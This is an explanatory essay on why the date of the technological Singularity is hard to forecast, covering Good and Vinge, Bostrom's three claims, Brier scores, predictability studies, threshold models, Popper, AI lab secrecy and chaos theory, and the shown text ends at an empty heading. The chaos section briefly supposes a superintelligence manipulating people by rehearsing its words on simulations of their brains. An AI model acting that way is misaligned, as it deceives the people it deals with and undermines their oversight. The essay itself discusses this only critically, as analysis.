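# Why the date of the Singularity is hard to forecast, and what forecasting can still offer

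## What a forecast of the Singularity's date has to predict

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technology change far faster than ever before. In most accounts, it would start with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. Writers have proposed dates for the Singularity since the 1960s. Their dates differ partly because they disagree about which event to date.

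### Two early dates

The best-known statement of the loop comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one had by the century's end.

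Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the event its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years. Vinge responded with calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still found that range reasonable, and it ends in four years.

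Vinge's event is broader than Good's. Vinge named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann said accelerating progress was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and made superhuman intelligence the core of the idea instead. The term's mathematical overtones have misled people ever since. In his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

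### Three claims under one name

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that people were using "the singularity" for at least three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technological change will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds much more capable than human ones will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that people today cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

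Bostrom then asked what we should say if the first two claims came true and the third failed. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one but Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling. It is more than verbal for anyone who wants a date, because the answer determines which observation would prove the forecast right. Vinge put superintelligence first and described Verticality as a plausible side effect of it.

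The term has gained more meanings since, and Sandberg collected nine of them in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, crediting Bostrom with the three main groups. One of the nine is the moment when the growth of technology starts to slow down after a long acceleration. A forecaster who uses that meaning has to predict the end of the acceleration, while most others are trying to predict its climax. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for the same thing, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The two terms are better kept apart, because an intelligence explosion is a mechanism and the Singularity is a period of history. This process could start and stop early, and superintelligence could also arrive by a slower path.

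The date of the Singularity can vary widely with the definition used. Under one definition, the Singularity begins when a machine first meets Good's description. Under another, it begins in the first year in which the output of the world economy doubles. (At growth of 3 per cent a year, a doubling takes about 23 years.) If Vinge is right about the speed of the runaway, the two dates nearly coincide. Max More, another of the thirteen commentators, expected much slower change because a superintelligent machine would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He thought that large further gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Someone who agrees with More could expect the machine in 2040 and the economic doubling in 2090, or never. The doubling could also come first. Bostrom expected very fast progress from mature nanotechnology,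 meaning machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, even without superintelligence, though he would not have called the result a singularity.

The first definition is also loose. Good's machine has to far outdo people at everything, whereas Vinge required only greater-than-human intelligence, reached by any of the four routes. Good's machine would meet Vinge's definition too, so Vinge's event cannot come later than Good's and may come much earlier. A careless choice of test can make the date earlier still. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

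Unpredictability is harder to date than the other two claims, because it depends on who is predicting. Alexander Chislenko, also one of the thirteen, argued that no one had a working model of modern civilisation, and that for most people this kind of singularity had already arrived.

### The date and what comes after it

Vinge's most quoted image of the Singularity is "an opaque wall across the future" that hides what comes after. He wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, felt this wall more and more. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now the wall was close. After the Singularity, he thought, people would be like animals trying to understand humans.

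Hanson rejected the comparison. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly, whereas humans have general language and developed sciences of the mind. Even if the best account of some future mind needed new concepts, someone could explain them to humans. Hanson saw no sharp horizon in our view of the future, which "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He thought the word "unknowable" had stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point.

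Vinge admitted to having no decisive argument against Hanson and defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress, though his intuition still favoured the stronger version. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to timing.

Bostrom objected to the strong version of the claim, that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity. If that were true, nobody could tell how any present action would affect that world, and there would be no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. This consequence does not show that the claim is false, since the future might really be beyond steering. As evidence against the claim, Bostrom listed things he thought people could foresee, and Yampolskiy (2019) reprints several of them in *Unpredictability of AI*. A superintelligence would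 probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Competing agents would behave in some respects as economics predicts. The builders of the first superintelligence would choose its values, which would then shape the world. This last prediction holds only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could prevent that.

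Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a short proof that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. The proof applies to exact actions. It does not rule out statistical forecasts that beat chance, and the outcome can often be forecast too. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not have predicted its exact moves, but they knew that it would try to win, and it did win.

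Even if no one can predict what happens after the Singularity, that doesn't rule out forecasting its date, because people and machines no more capable than people do the work that leads up to it. Good treated the two questions separately in 1965. He gave odds on the first ultraintelligent machine but declined to guess how its successors would work, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

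The separation breaks down under the second definition above, which is based on how fast the economy doubles. The time from the first superintelligent machine to a twelve-month doubling depends on what superintelligent machines do, which lies beyond the wall. A forecaster who uses this definition therefore needs a view about what those machines will do, unlike one who uses Good's.

### What to ask of a forecaster

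Michael Nielsen, a physicist and another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that calling an event predictable rarely means that anyone is certain it will happen. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a high probability of winning. Prediction in this sense means having good reasons to consider some outcomes more likely than others.

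A rational forecaster, who draws the best possible conclusions from the available evidence, can reasonably be expected to give a probability distribution over dates for the Singularity, but not the right year. The distribution gives the probability, for each year, that the Singularity will have happened by then. As an illustration, a forecaster might say 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100, leaving 20 per cent for later or never. Two rational forecasters with different evidence can give different distributions without either making a mistake.

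Good and Vinge each gave part of such a distribution. Good gave one point, a probability above 50 per cent by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge gave a range and said a date outside it would surprise him, but he did not say how unlikely that was.

Vinge also described a disagreement at a 1992 workshop that a full distribution would have to cover. Most participants thought that computers would match the raw processing power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion and the Singularity might never come. A forecaster who cannot tell which group is right has to give each some weight, which produces a wide distribution with a real chance that the Singularity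 never comes. On the email list where the 1998 discussion continued, Vinge ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome, behind a very sudden one.

A standard way to check probability forecasts is to measure their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. The Singularity will happen at most once, so nobody can measure calibration on it. One can only look at a forecaster's record on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

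The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose that Good's "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent. No ultraintelligent machine appeared by the end of the century, so his score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A sceptic who had said 10 per cent would have scored 0.01, and a person who says 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. If the machine had appeared, Good would have scored 0.16 and the sceptic 0.81.

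Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes that an event has probability p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so stating a probability above or below p makes the expected score worse. A single score is still weak evidence of skill, because events correctly given a 60 per cent chance should fail to happen four times in ten.

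Careful forecasters usually start by looking for a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Comparable cases for the Singularity are hard to find. Vinge compared it to the rise of human life on Earth, which happened once. Platt's remark about thirty years of premature promises suggests a different base rate, which is how often people have been right when they announced that superhuman machines were near. That record is a reason to distrust confident announcements, but it can't rule out that the machines are near now, because every announcement before the first correct one would have been wrong anyway.

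The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays better than a simple baseline such as the long-run average. A weather forecast for tomorrow beats the seasonal average, but a forecast for a particular day three months away does not. The horizon differs from Vinge's wall because it moves forward with the present, while the wall stays at the event. If the Singularity lies beyond the horizon of every available method, the best distribution over its date will be little better than a crude guess.

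Several difficulties keep the distribution wide:

- Forecasters lack some of the evidence they need, and some of what they have is wrong.
- In certain systems a tiny error about the present grows until it swamps the forecast, even for someone who knows all the rules.
- People, companies and governments react to one another, and also to the forecasts.
- A trend yields a date only when someone adds a threshold and assumes that the trend will last, and different curves can fit the same past equally well.
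- Change may become too fast for anyone to measure it and respond in time.

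## Missing and inaccurate information

Even a rational forecaster lacks many of the facts that bear on the Singularity's date, and thinking harder will not supply them. Available data explain only part of most social outcomes. People conceal what they would do if circumstances changed. Some of the discoveries that matter have not been made yet, and companies keep part of what they know about AI to themselves.

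### How much the data can explain

Researchers can measure how well data predict an outcome if there are many cases to study. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) did this for Twitter posts in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, starting with a simple model that separates missing knowledge from luck.

In the model, the success of a thing, such as a film, a firm or a post, is s = f(q) + ε. Here q is quality, which covers every stable feature that helps the thing succeed. The function f turns quality into expected success, and ε is luck, which averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. Even things of exactly the same quality will differ in success, because some are luckier. The average variance among things of equal quality, divided by the variance among all things, is

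F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R².

F is the share of the variance that remains when the forecaster knows the quality exactly, and R² is the share that quality explains. Perfect forecasts are possible if F is 0, because quality then fully determines the outcome, while if F is 1 the forecaster can do no better than state the average every time. Real forecasters know neither q nor f exactly, so their R² is lower than 1 − F.

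An R² of one half reduces the typical error by only about 29%. Variance is in squared units, so the typical error shrinks with the square root of the share of variance left unexplained. If a forecaster's dates for some event typically miss by 30 years, data that explain half the variance would cut the typical miss to 30 × √0.5, or about 21 years.

Martin and colleagues collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They tried to predict how many times other users would repost each one, using only information available before it was published. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week. The content of a post explained less than 5 per cent of the variance, while basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20 per cent. Adding the author's past success raised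 the figure to 42 per cent, or 48 per cent for the posts with the most complete data. Adding further information did not improve it much.

Martin and colleagues discuss an older model that explained only about a third of the variance but was nearly perfectly calibrated. Its predictions for groups of posts were very close to the groups' averages. A forecaster can therefore be right on average and still make large errors about individual cases, such as the Singularity.

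The unexplained half could be due to luck or to data that nobody had collected. To investigate, the researchers built an artificial network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection, and ran 8 billion cascades through it. They knew the quality of every post, defined as the average number of new people each user would infect. With settings that resembled Twitter and every post equally infectious, the highest possible R² was 0.93. It fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied between posts by just 15 per cent, probably because the few very infectious posts spread much further and much less predictably. Errors in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness also lowered R² considerably. In one setting, R² was 0.8 when the estimate was typically off by 20 per cent, and below 0.6 when it was off by 30 per cent.

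The artificial network is much simpler than Twitter, so these numbers illustrate how a ceiling arises but do not measure the real one. Martin and colleagues accept that someone might find better data, but they doubt it would help much, because one crude fact, the author's past success, predicted almost as well as everything else combined.

Human lives have proved harder to predict than posts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study that had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The 160 teams received thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the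 family had been evicted. The organisers kept some families' outcomes secret and scored the teams on those, so no team could tune its model to the answers.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple four-variable benchmark model did almost as well as the best entries. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction method. This suggests that the teams all lacked the same information, which better methods would not have supplied.

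An R² of 0.05 is a very small gain. For example, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the base rate of eviction in the contest's training data as 6 per cent. Someone who predicted 6 per cent for every family would have a Brier score of about 0.056 (0.06 × 0.94). An R² of 0.05 improves that to 0.054.

Different data can make more accurate predictions possible. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, AI models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education, and did about as well as or better than predictions from genetic data or expert assessments. An R² therefore describes how well a particular set of data and methods predicts an outcome, and it can't prove that the unexplained variation is luck.

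The Singularity's date may be more predictable than a family's fortunes, because it may depend mostly on totals, such as worldwide spending on AI. Totals are usually easier to predict than individual cases. For example, a forecaster who cannot tell which post will spread may still estimate next month's total number of posts quite well. If the date instead depends on a single breakthrough by one team, the Twitter result about individual posts is the better guide.

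The other reason is that forecasters can watch the process unfold. Martin and colleagues excluded this kind of evidence from their study. For instance, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings because films that start well tend to keep doing well. People who predict the Singularity from the abilities of current AI systems use this kind of evidence. It should become more informative as the event approaches, provided that current systems are an early stage of the process that leads to it.

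### What people conceal

Data about the present also leave out what people would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how much can depend on this. He imagined 100 people milling around in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number.

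The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter. This change raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51 and reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

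In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at step t, and let G(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = G(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when G(r) = r. The outcome depends on the whole shape of G. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. A forecaster with a poll that measured the average attitude perfectly, but the spread only roughly, could not know which outcome to expect.

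Chance differences in who is in the crowd have the same effect. Suppose a city's population has the even spread of thresholds in the first example, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from it. Granovetter calculated that in 37 per cent of cases the crowd will contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. In a further 14 per cent, one person riots alone. Two crowds from the same city a week apart could behave completely differently, even if nothing in the city had changed.

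These results depend on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people make occasional mistakes, joining a little too early or holding back a little too long. They simulated random crowds of 100 at the point where Granovetter had found the jump. Without mistakes, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot died out in the rest. With an average error rate of about 3 per cent, every crowd ended in a full riot within 25 steps. A gap in the thresholds then only delays a riot, because someone eventually joins by mistake and fills it.

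Mistakes can also make a crowd harder to predict. Macy and Evtushenko studied crowds with too few people willing to start a riot. Without mistakes, these crowds reliably stayed calm, but when people made mistakes, a few sometimes set off a riot by accident. Whether small gaps in a forecaster's knowledge of a crowd matter therefore depends on the crowd, and the forecaster may not know which kind it is.

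Granovetter assumed that everyone had complete information. In a dictatorship, people have good reason to lie about their thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification and used it to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. Let S be the share of people whom a person expects to back the opposition publicly, and let x, between 0 and 1, be that person's private sympathy for it. Simplifying Kuran's notation a little, the two choices are worth

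- f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) for supporting the government in public, and
- g(S) + N(x) for supporting the opposition.

The functions f and g give the social rewards of each side, which grow with the number of people on it. N is the value of being honest, which is higher when a person's public position is closer to their private one. When S is small, even people who detest the government may find it safer to praise it. If S rises a little, those with the strongest private sympathies switch sides. This raises S further, so people with weaker sympathies find it worthwhile to switch too. Each person has a threshold, as in Granovetter's crowd, but it depends on private feelings that no one else can observe.

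The Iranian revolution is Kuran's main historical case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The Shah's opponents didn't foresee his fall either. As late as December 1978, aides of Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. Both the CIA and Khomeini's aides had excellent access to information and a lot to lose by being wrong.

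Such revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Kuran argues that this is because success makes it safe for people to voice grievances they had hidden, and historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent. Anyone who studies past revolutions to predict the next one is likely to overestimate how much observers could have known beforehand.

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell the year Kuran's paper appeared, and he later explained their fall in the same way. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled one another and foreign observers. Each person who disliked the government saw a population that seemed to accept it, so the government looked invincible. Once enough people were no longer afraid to speak openly, public opposition grew very quickly.

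This account leaves out the governments' own choices. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2016) points out that by the mid-1980s some specialists had noticed the economic decline and were predicting popular upheavals. They usually assumed that the governments would crush any revolt by force, as had happened in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981. As late as May 1988, American intelligence services rated the chance of a serious challenge to communist control over the next five years as between remote and low. In Slantchev and Matush's view, the real surprise was that governments with large and apparently loyal security forces chose not to use them.

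They argue that a ruler may gain by ending repression. While the ruler suppresses all protest, supporters have little reason to take risks to defend the government. If the ruler stops, supporters can see that they may lose everything, and some of them will act. The ruler is betting that supporters will outweigh opponents, and in Eastern Europe that bet failed. On this account, forecasters needed to know what a few leaders would decide as well as what millions of people secretly felt. The two explanations are compatible, since a ruler who knew everyone's true feelings would not need to bet.

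AI forecasters lack similar information. The date of the Singularity may depend on whether governments would halt AI development after a serious accident, or whether a company would slow down if its competitors did. Officials and executives have reasons to conceal their intentions, and may not have formed any. Opinion polls and public statements mostly show what people are willing to say under present conditions.

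### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Even complete honesty would not help with knowledge that does not exist. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, made this the basis of an argument against predicting history. Popper was attacking the idea that history follows laws which a science of society could discover and use to foretell the future. The core of the argument has three steps:

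1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first step is easy to accept, particularly for the Singularity, which by definition follows from a change in technology. The second needs a defence. If a scientist could predict today the theory she will discover next year, including the reasons for believing it, she would already have the theory and so could not discover it next year. In Popper's words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He applied the point to calculating machines, since no machine can produce its own future results ahead of time, and to whole societies, because scientists who pool their predictions face the same obstacle. Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict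 a superintelligence's exact decisions has a similar structure.

Popper's argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that they depend on new knowledge. He accepted that economists, for example, could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

The obvious reply is that a forecaster doesn't need to know what a discovery will contain to estimate its date. Popper's defence of the second step shows only that nobody can state a future theory in advance, so it may still be possible to estimate when someone will find one.

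The history of science gives this reply some support. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and decades later they built a particle accelerator that could find it if it had roughly the expected properties. Before the machine started, they could reasonably estimate how many years of data they would need, and they announced the discovery in 2012. This is an easy test because they already had the theory and were waiting for confirmation. Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder test because mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove but not how, and the proof took more than 350 years. A mathematician in 1900 could have given a probability that someone would prove it within a century, but hardly a useful date. No one could have given even a probability for the discovery of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen found by accident in 1895, because no one was looking for them.

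Good's ultraintelligent machine is more like the proof of Fermat's theorem than the discovery of X-rays, because people can describe what they are looking for. Many are trying to build it, but nobody knows for certain which ideas it requires. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a probability distribution over dates without any knowledge of those ideas. If n attempts have all failed, and nothing else is known about the chance of success, the probability that the next m attempts will also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had failed to build such a machine for 70 years. If each year counts as one attempt, the probability that the next ten will also fail is 71/81, which leaves a 12 per cent chance of success.

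The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. If a forecaster instead starts in 2012, when the neural-network methods behind current AI began to spread widely, there are 14 years of failure, and the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 15/25, or 40 per cent. The rule also gives every year equal weight, although far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956, and it leaves out what present systems can already do. It meets Popper's objection because it produces probabilities without describing any future discovery, but those probabilities are only rough.

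Popper's argument keeps some force in one case, where the content of a discovery affects the dates of later ones. For example, a method that let AI systems do most AI research would bring forward every discovery that came after it. A forecaster who does not know what the method is, or how well it would work, cannot tell how much sooner those discoveries would come. Good's feedback loop consists entirely of discoveries like this, so this difficulty is greatest close to the Singularity.

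The difficulty of forecasting the date therefore depends partly on how many new ideas are still missing. If present methods with more computing power would be enough, the date depends mainly on money, chips and electricity, and Popper's argument has little bearing on it. If several unknown ideas are necessary, a forecaster has to guess how many there are and how long each will take, which can spread the forecast's probability over decades.

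### What the public does not know about AI

AI companies have some of the information that outside forecasters lack. They usually test a new model before releasing it, and they do not release every model they build. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June. For about two months, most outside forecasters knew that the stronger model existed but could not try it.

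Outsiders had to rely on what others published about the AI model Mythos. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. When a developer announces a model, outsiders may therefore underestimate it because they have never seen it, or overestimate it because of a few impressive results.

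Secrecy about new models does more harm to forecasts when the delay before the public sees them varies. If the public always saw models six months late, a forecaster could allow for six months. But if the delay grows from three months to nine over the course of a year, the public sees only six months' worth of progress in that year, and AI appears to advance at half its true speed. If the delay then shrinks, progress appears to speed up even though its pace in the laboratories has not changed. Outsiders rarely know the delay, so they cannot reliably correct for it. Employees of a leading company have better information about its models, but not about its competitors'.

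Published figures can also be wrong. In September 2026, many news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (a year's revenue estimated from a shorter recent period) at $70 billion. Axios corrected this to about $50 billion in "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported" (October 2026). According to its sources, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do. A forecaster therefore cannot directly compare OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's revenue.

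Forecasters care about revenue because it helps pay for the computers that train future models. An error in the revenue figure can shift a projected date considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's revenue had been $25 billion a year earlier, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach $1 trillion. With the correct figure of $50 billion, revenue has doubled in a year, and at that rate it would reach $1 trillion in about 4.3 years. With the mistaken figure of $70 billion, revenue has grown 2.8 times in a year and would reach $1 trillion in about 2.6 years. The error brings the date forward by raising both the starting point and the growth rate.

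A reader who missed the correction would also misread later news. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (December 2026) summarised in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...". Someone who still believed the September figure would conclude that OpenAI had lost $20 billion of annual revenue in two months, when revenue had in fact stayed roughly level.

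## How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, fixed rules determine the future, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Forecasters never know the starting state exactly, so their forecasts eventually fail. Most of the evidence comes from the weather. It is much less clear whether societies are chaotic in the same sense.

### A rounded number

Around 1960, many forecasters believed that simple statistical rules, which predict tomorrow's weather as a weighted sum of today's measurements, would do at least as well as solving the equations of the atmosphere. Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, recounts that Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, doubted this and decided to make artificial weather on a computer to see how well the statistical rules could reproduce it. Weather that repeated itself would have been too easy a test, so he looked for equations whose solutions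 never repeat and found a set with 12 variables.

One day Lorenz wanted a closer look at part of a run. He typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the computer. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, which looked nothing like the original run. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) quotes his explanation that the printout showed only three decimal places to save space, while the computer worked with more. According to the American Physical Society, Lorenz had entered .506 where the computer's memory held .506127. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four days, and all resemblance disappeared sometime in the second month. At that rate, a difference of 0.000127 grows to 1 after about 13 doublings, or 52 days, which is consistent with his account.

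Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in just three equations, which describe a fluid heated from below. He also gave a general reason for it. Suppose the variables of a system stay within fixed bounds, as temperatures and wind speeds do. Given enough time, the system must come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same course as before, and would go on nearly repeating itself. Small differences must therefore grow in any bounded system that never settles into repetition.

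The atmosphere does not appear to repeat itself. Lorenz concluded that, without exact knowledge of the present, "prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible by any method". His results did not show whether "sufficiently distant" meant "a few days or a few centuries".

### The forecast horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow in a chaotic system. An initial error δ₀ grows to about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, the horizon T is the time at which δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

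T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

*Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, derives this formula and notes that T depends mainly on λ. The initial error matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm.

The logistic map, a one-line rule that turns each number between 0 and 1 into the next, shows how chaos magnifies small errors. In its chaotic form the rule is x → 4x(1 − x). Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small errors double at each step on average. This is because, when x is written as sin²(πy/2) with y between 0 and 1, the rule becomes y → 2y for y below one half and y → 2 − 2y for y above it, and both formulas double a small error in y. Lorenz used this doubling rule in 1963 as an idealised version of his fluid.

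Suppose a forecaster measures x with an error of 10⁻⁶ and can tolerate an error of 0.1. The forecast horizon is then ln(100,000)/ln 2, or about 17 steps. The table shows the map's values from two starting points that differ by one millionth.

| Step | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.200001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5854 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1487 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.0107 | 0.007 |
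| 17 | 0.0617 | 0.1625 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.8200 | 0.0314 | 0.79 |

For the first ten steps a forecaster might think the problem solved. Ten steps later the forecast is useless.

For the logistic map, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about 10 steps, which moves the horizon from 17 to 27. Doubling the horizon to about 34 steps would require measuring 100,000 times more precisely. If the error instead grew by a fixed amount at each step, as the error in a car's predicted position does when our estimate of its speed is slightly off, measuring a thousand times more precisely would make the horizon a thousand times longer.

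The rule has to be accurate too. A forecaster who measures x perfectly but uses 3.999999 instead of 4 adds an error of up to a quarter of a millionth at every step, and the map amplifies each one. This forecast fails after about as many steps as one that starts from a slightly wrong value.

The formula gives only a typical horizon. On the logistic map, an error shrinks if x is very close to one half and grows almost fourfold if x is close to 0 or 1. Boffetta and colleagues also stress that the Lyapunov exponent describes extremely small errors over very long times. A single growth rate can be misleading once errors are large, or if parts of a system change at very different speeds.

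The forecaster in the example already knows the rule and calculates without error, so greater intelligence can help only by finding a better way to measure x. Even a very large improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only a few steps.

### Would greater intelligence help?

Jeffrey Heninger applied this reasoning to superintelligence in a post about pinball for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In his simplified game, a ball moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 cm wide. Suppose that the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d:

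1. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at an angle that is wrong by at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles the error in the angle.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least 2dL/R, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much more precise start, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras might predict better than people after eight bounces, but it would soon reach the same limit. Even a thousandfold gain in precision would extend the prediction by only about four bounces,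 according to the horizon formula.

Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to the flippers, so the ball spends little time in the chaotic part of the board.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to human beings. Some brain activity is chaotic, and errors in predicting it typically grow severalfold in less than a second. Even an extremely accurate simulation of someone's brain might therefore soon stop matching the original, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people by testing its words on simulations of them first. This argument is more speculative than the pinball calculation. Researchers find it hard to distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of the whole brain, and people often predict one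 another quite well without any simulation.

One objection to the argument that chaos limits what a superintelligence could achieve is that it would apply equally to people. Despite chaos, people have built cities and landed on the Moon by finding the parts of the world that behave regularly and relying on those. Chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level only if people had already found most of the regularities. Nobody has shown this, and the steady arrival of new technology suggests otherwise.

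Another objection is that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration of its support can hold it upright. Someone who can nudge the logistic map slightly at every step needs to predict only a step or two ahead to control it. AI Impacts similarly concedes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds if they keep adjusting what they do. The group also accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems, and doubts that humans with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

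Heninger's pinball calculation shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict a particular chaotic motion, and both objections are compatible with that limit. They concern what an agent can accomplish when it can choose which systems to rely on and intervene in them. Someone who only wants to forecast a date can do neither, so the calculation is more relevant to them than the objections are.

### Errors that spread from small scales to large

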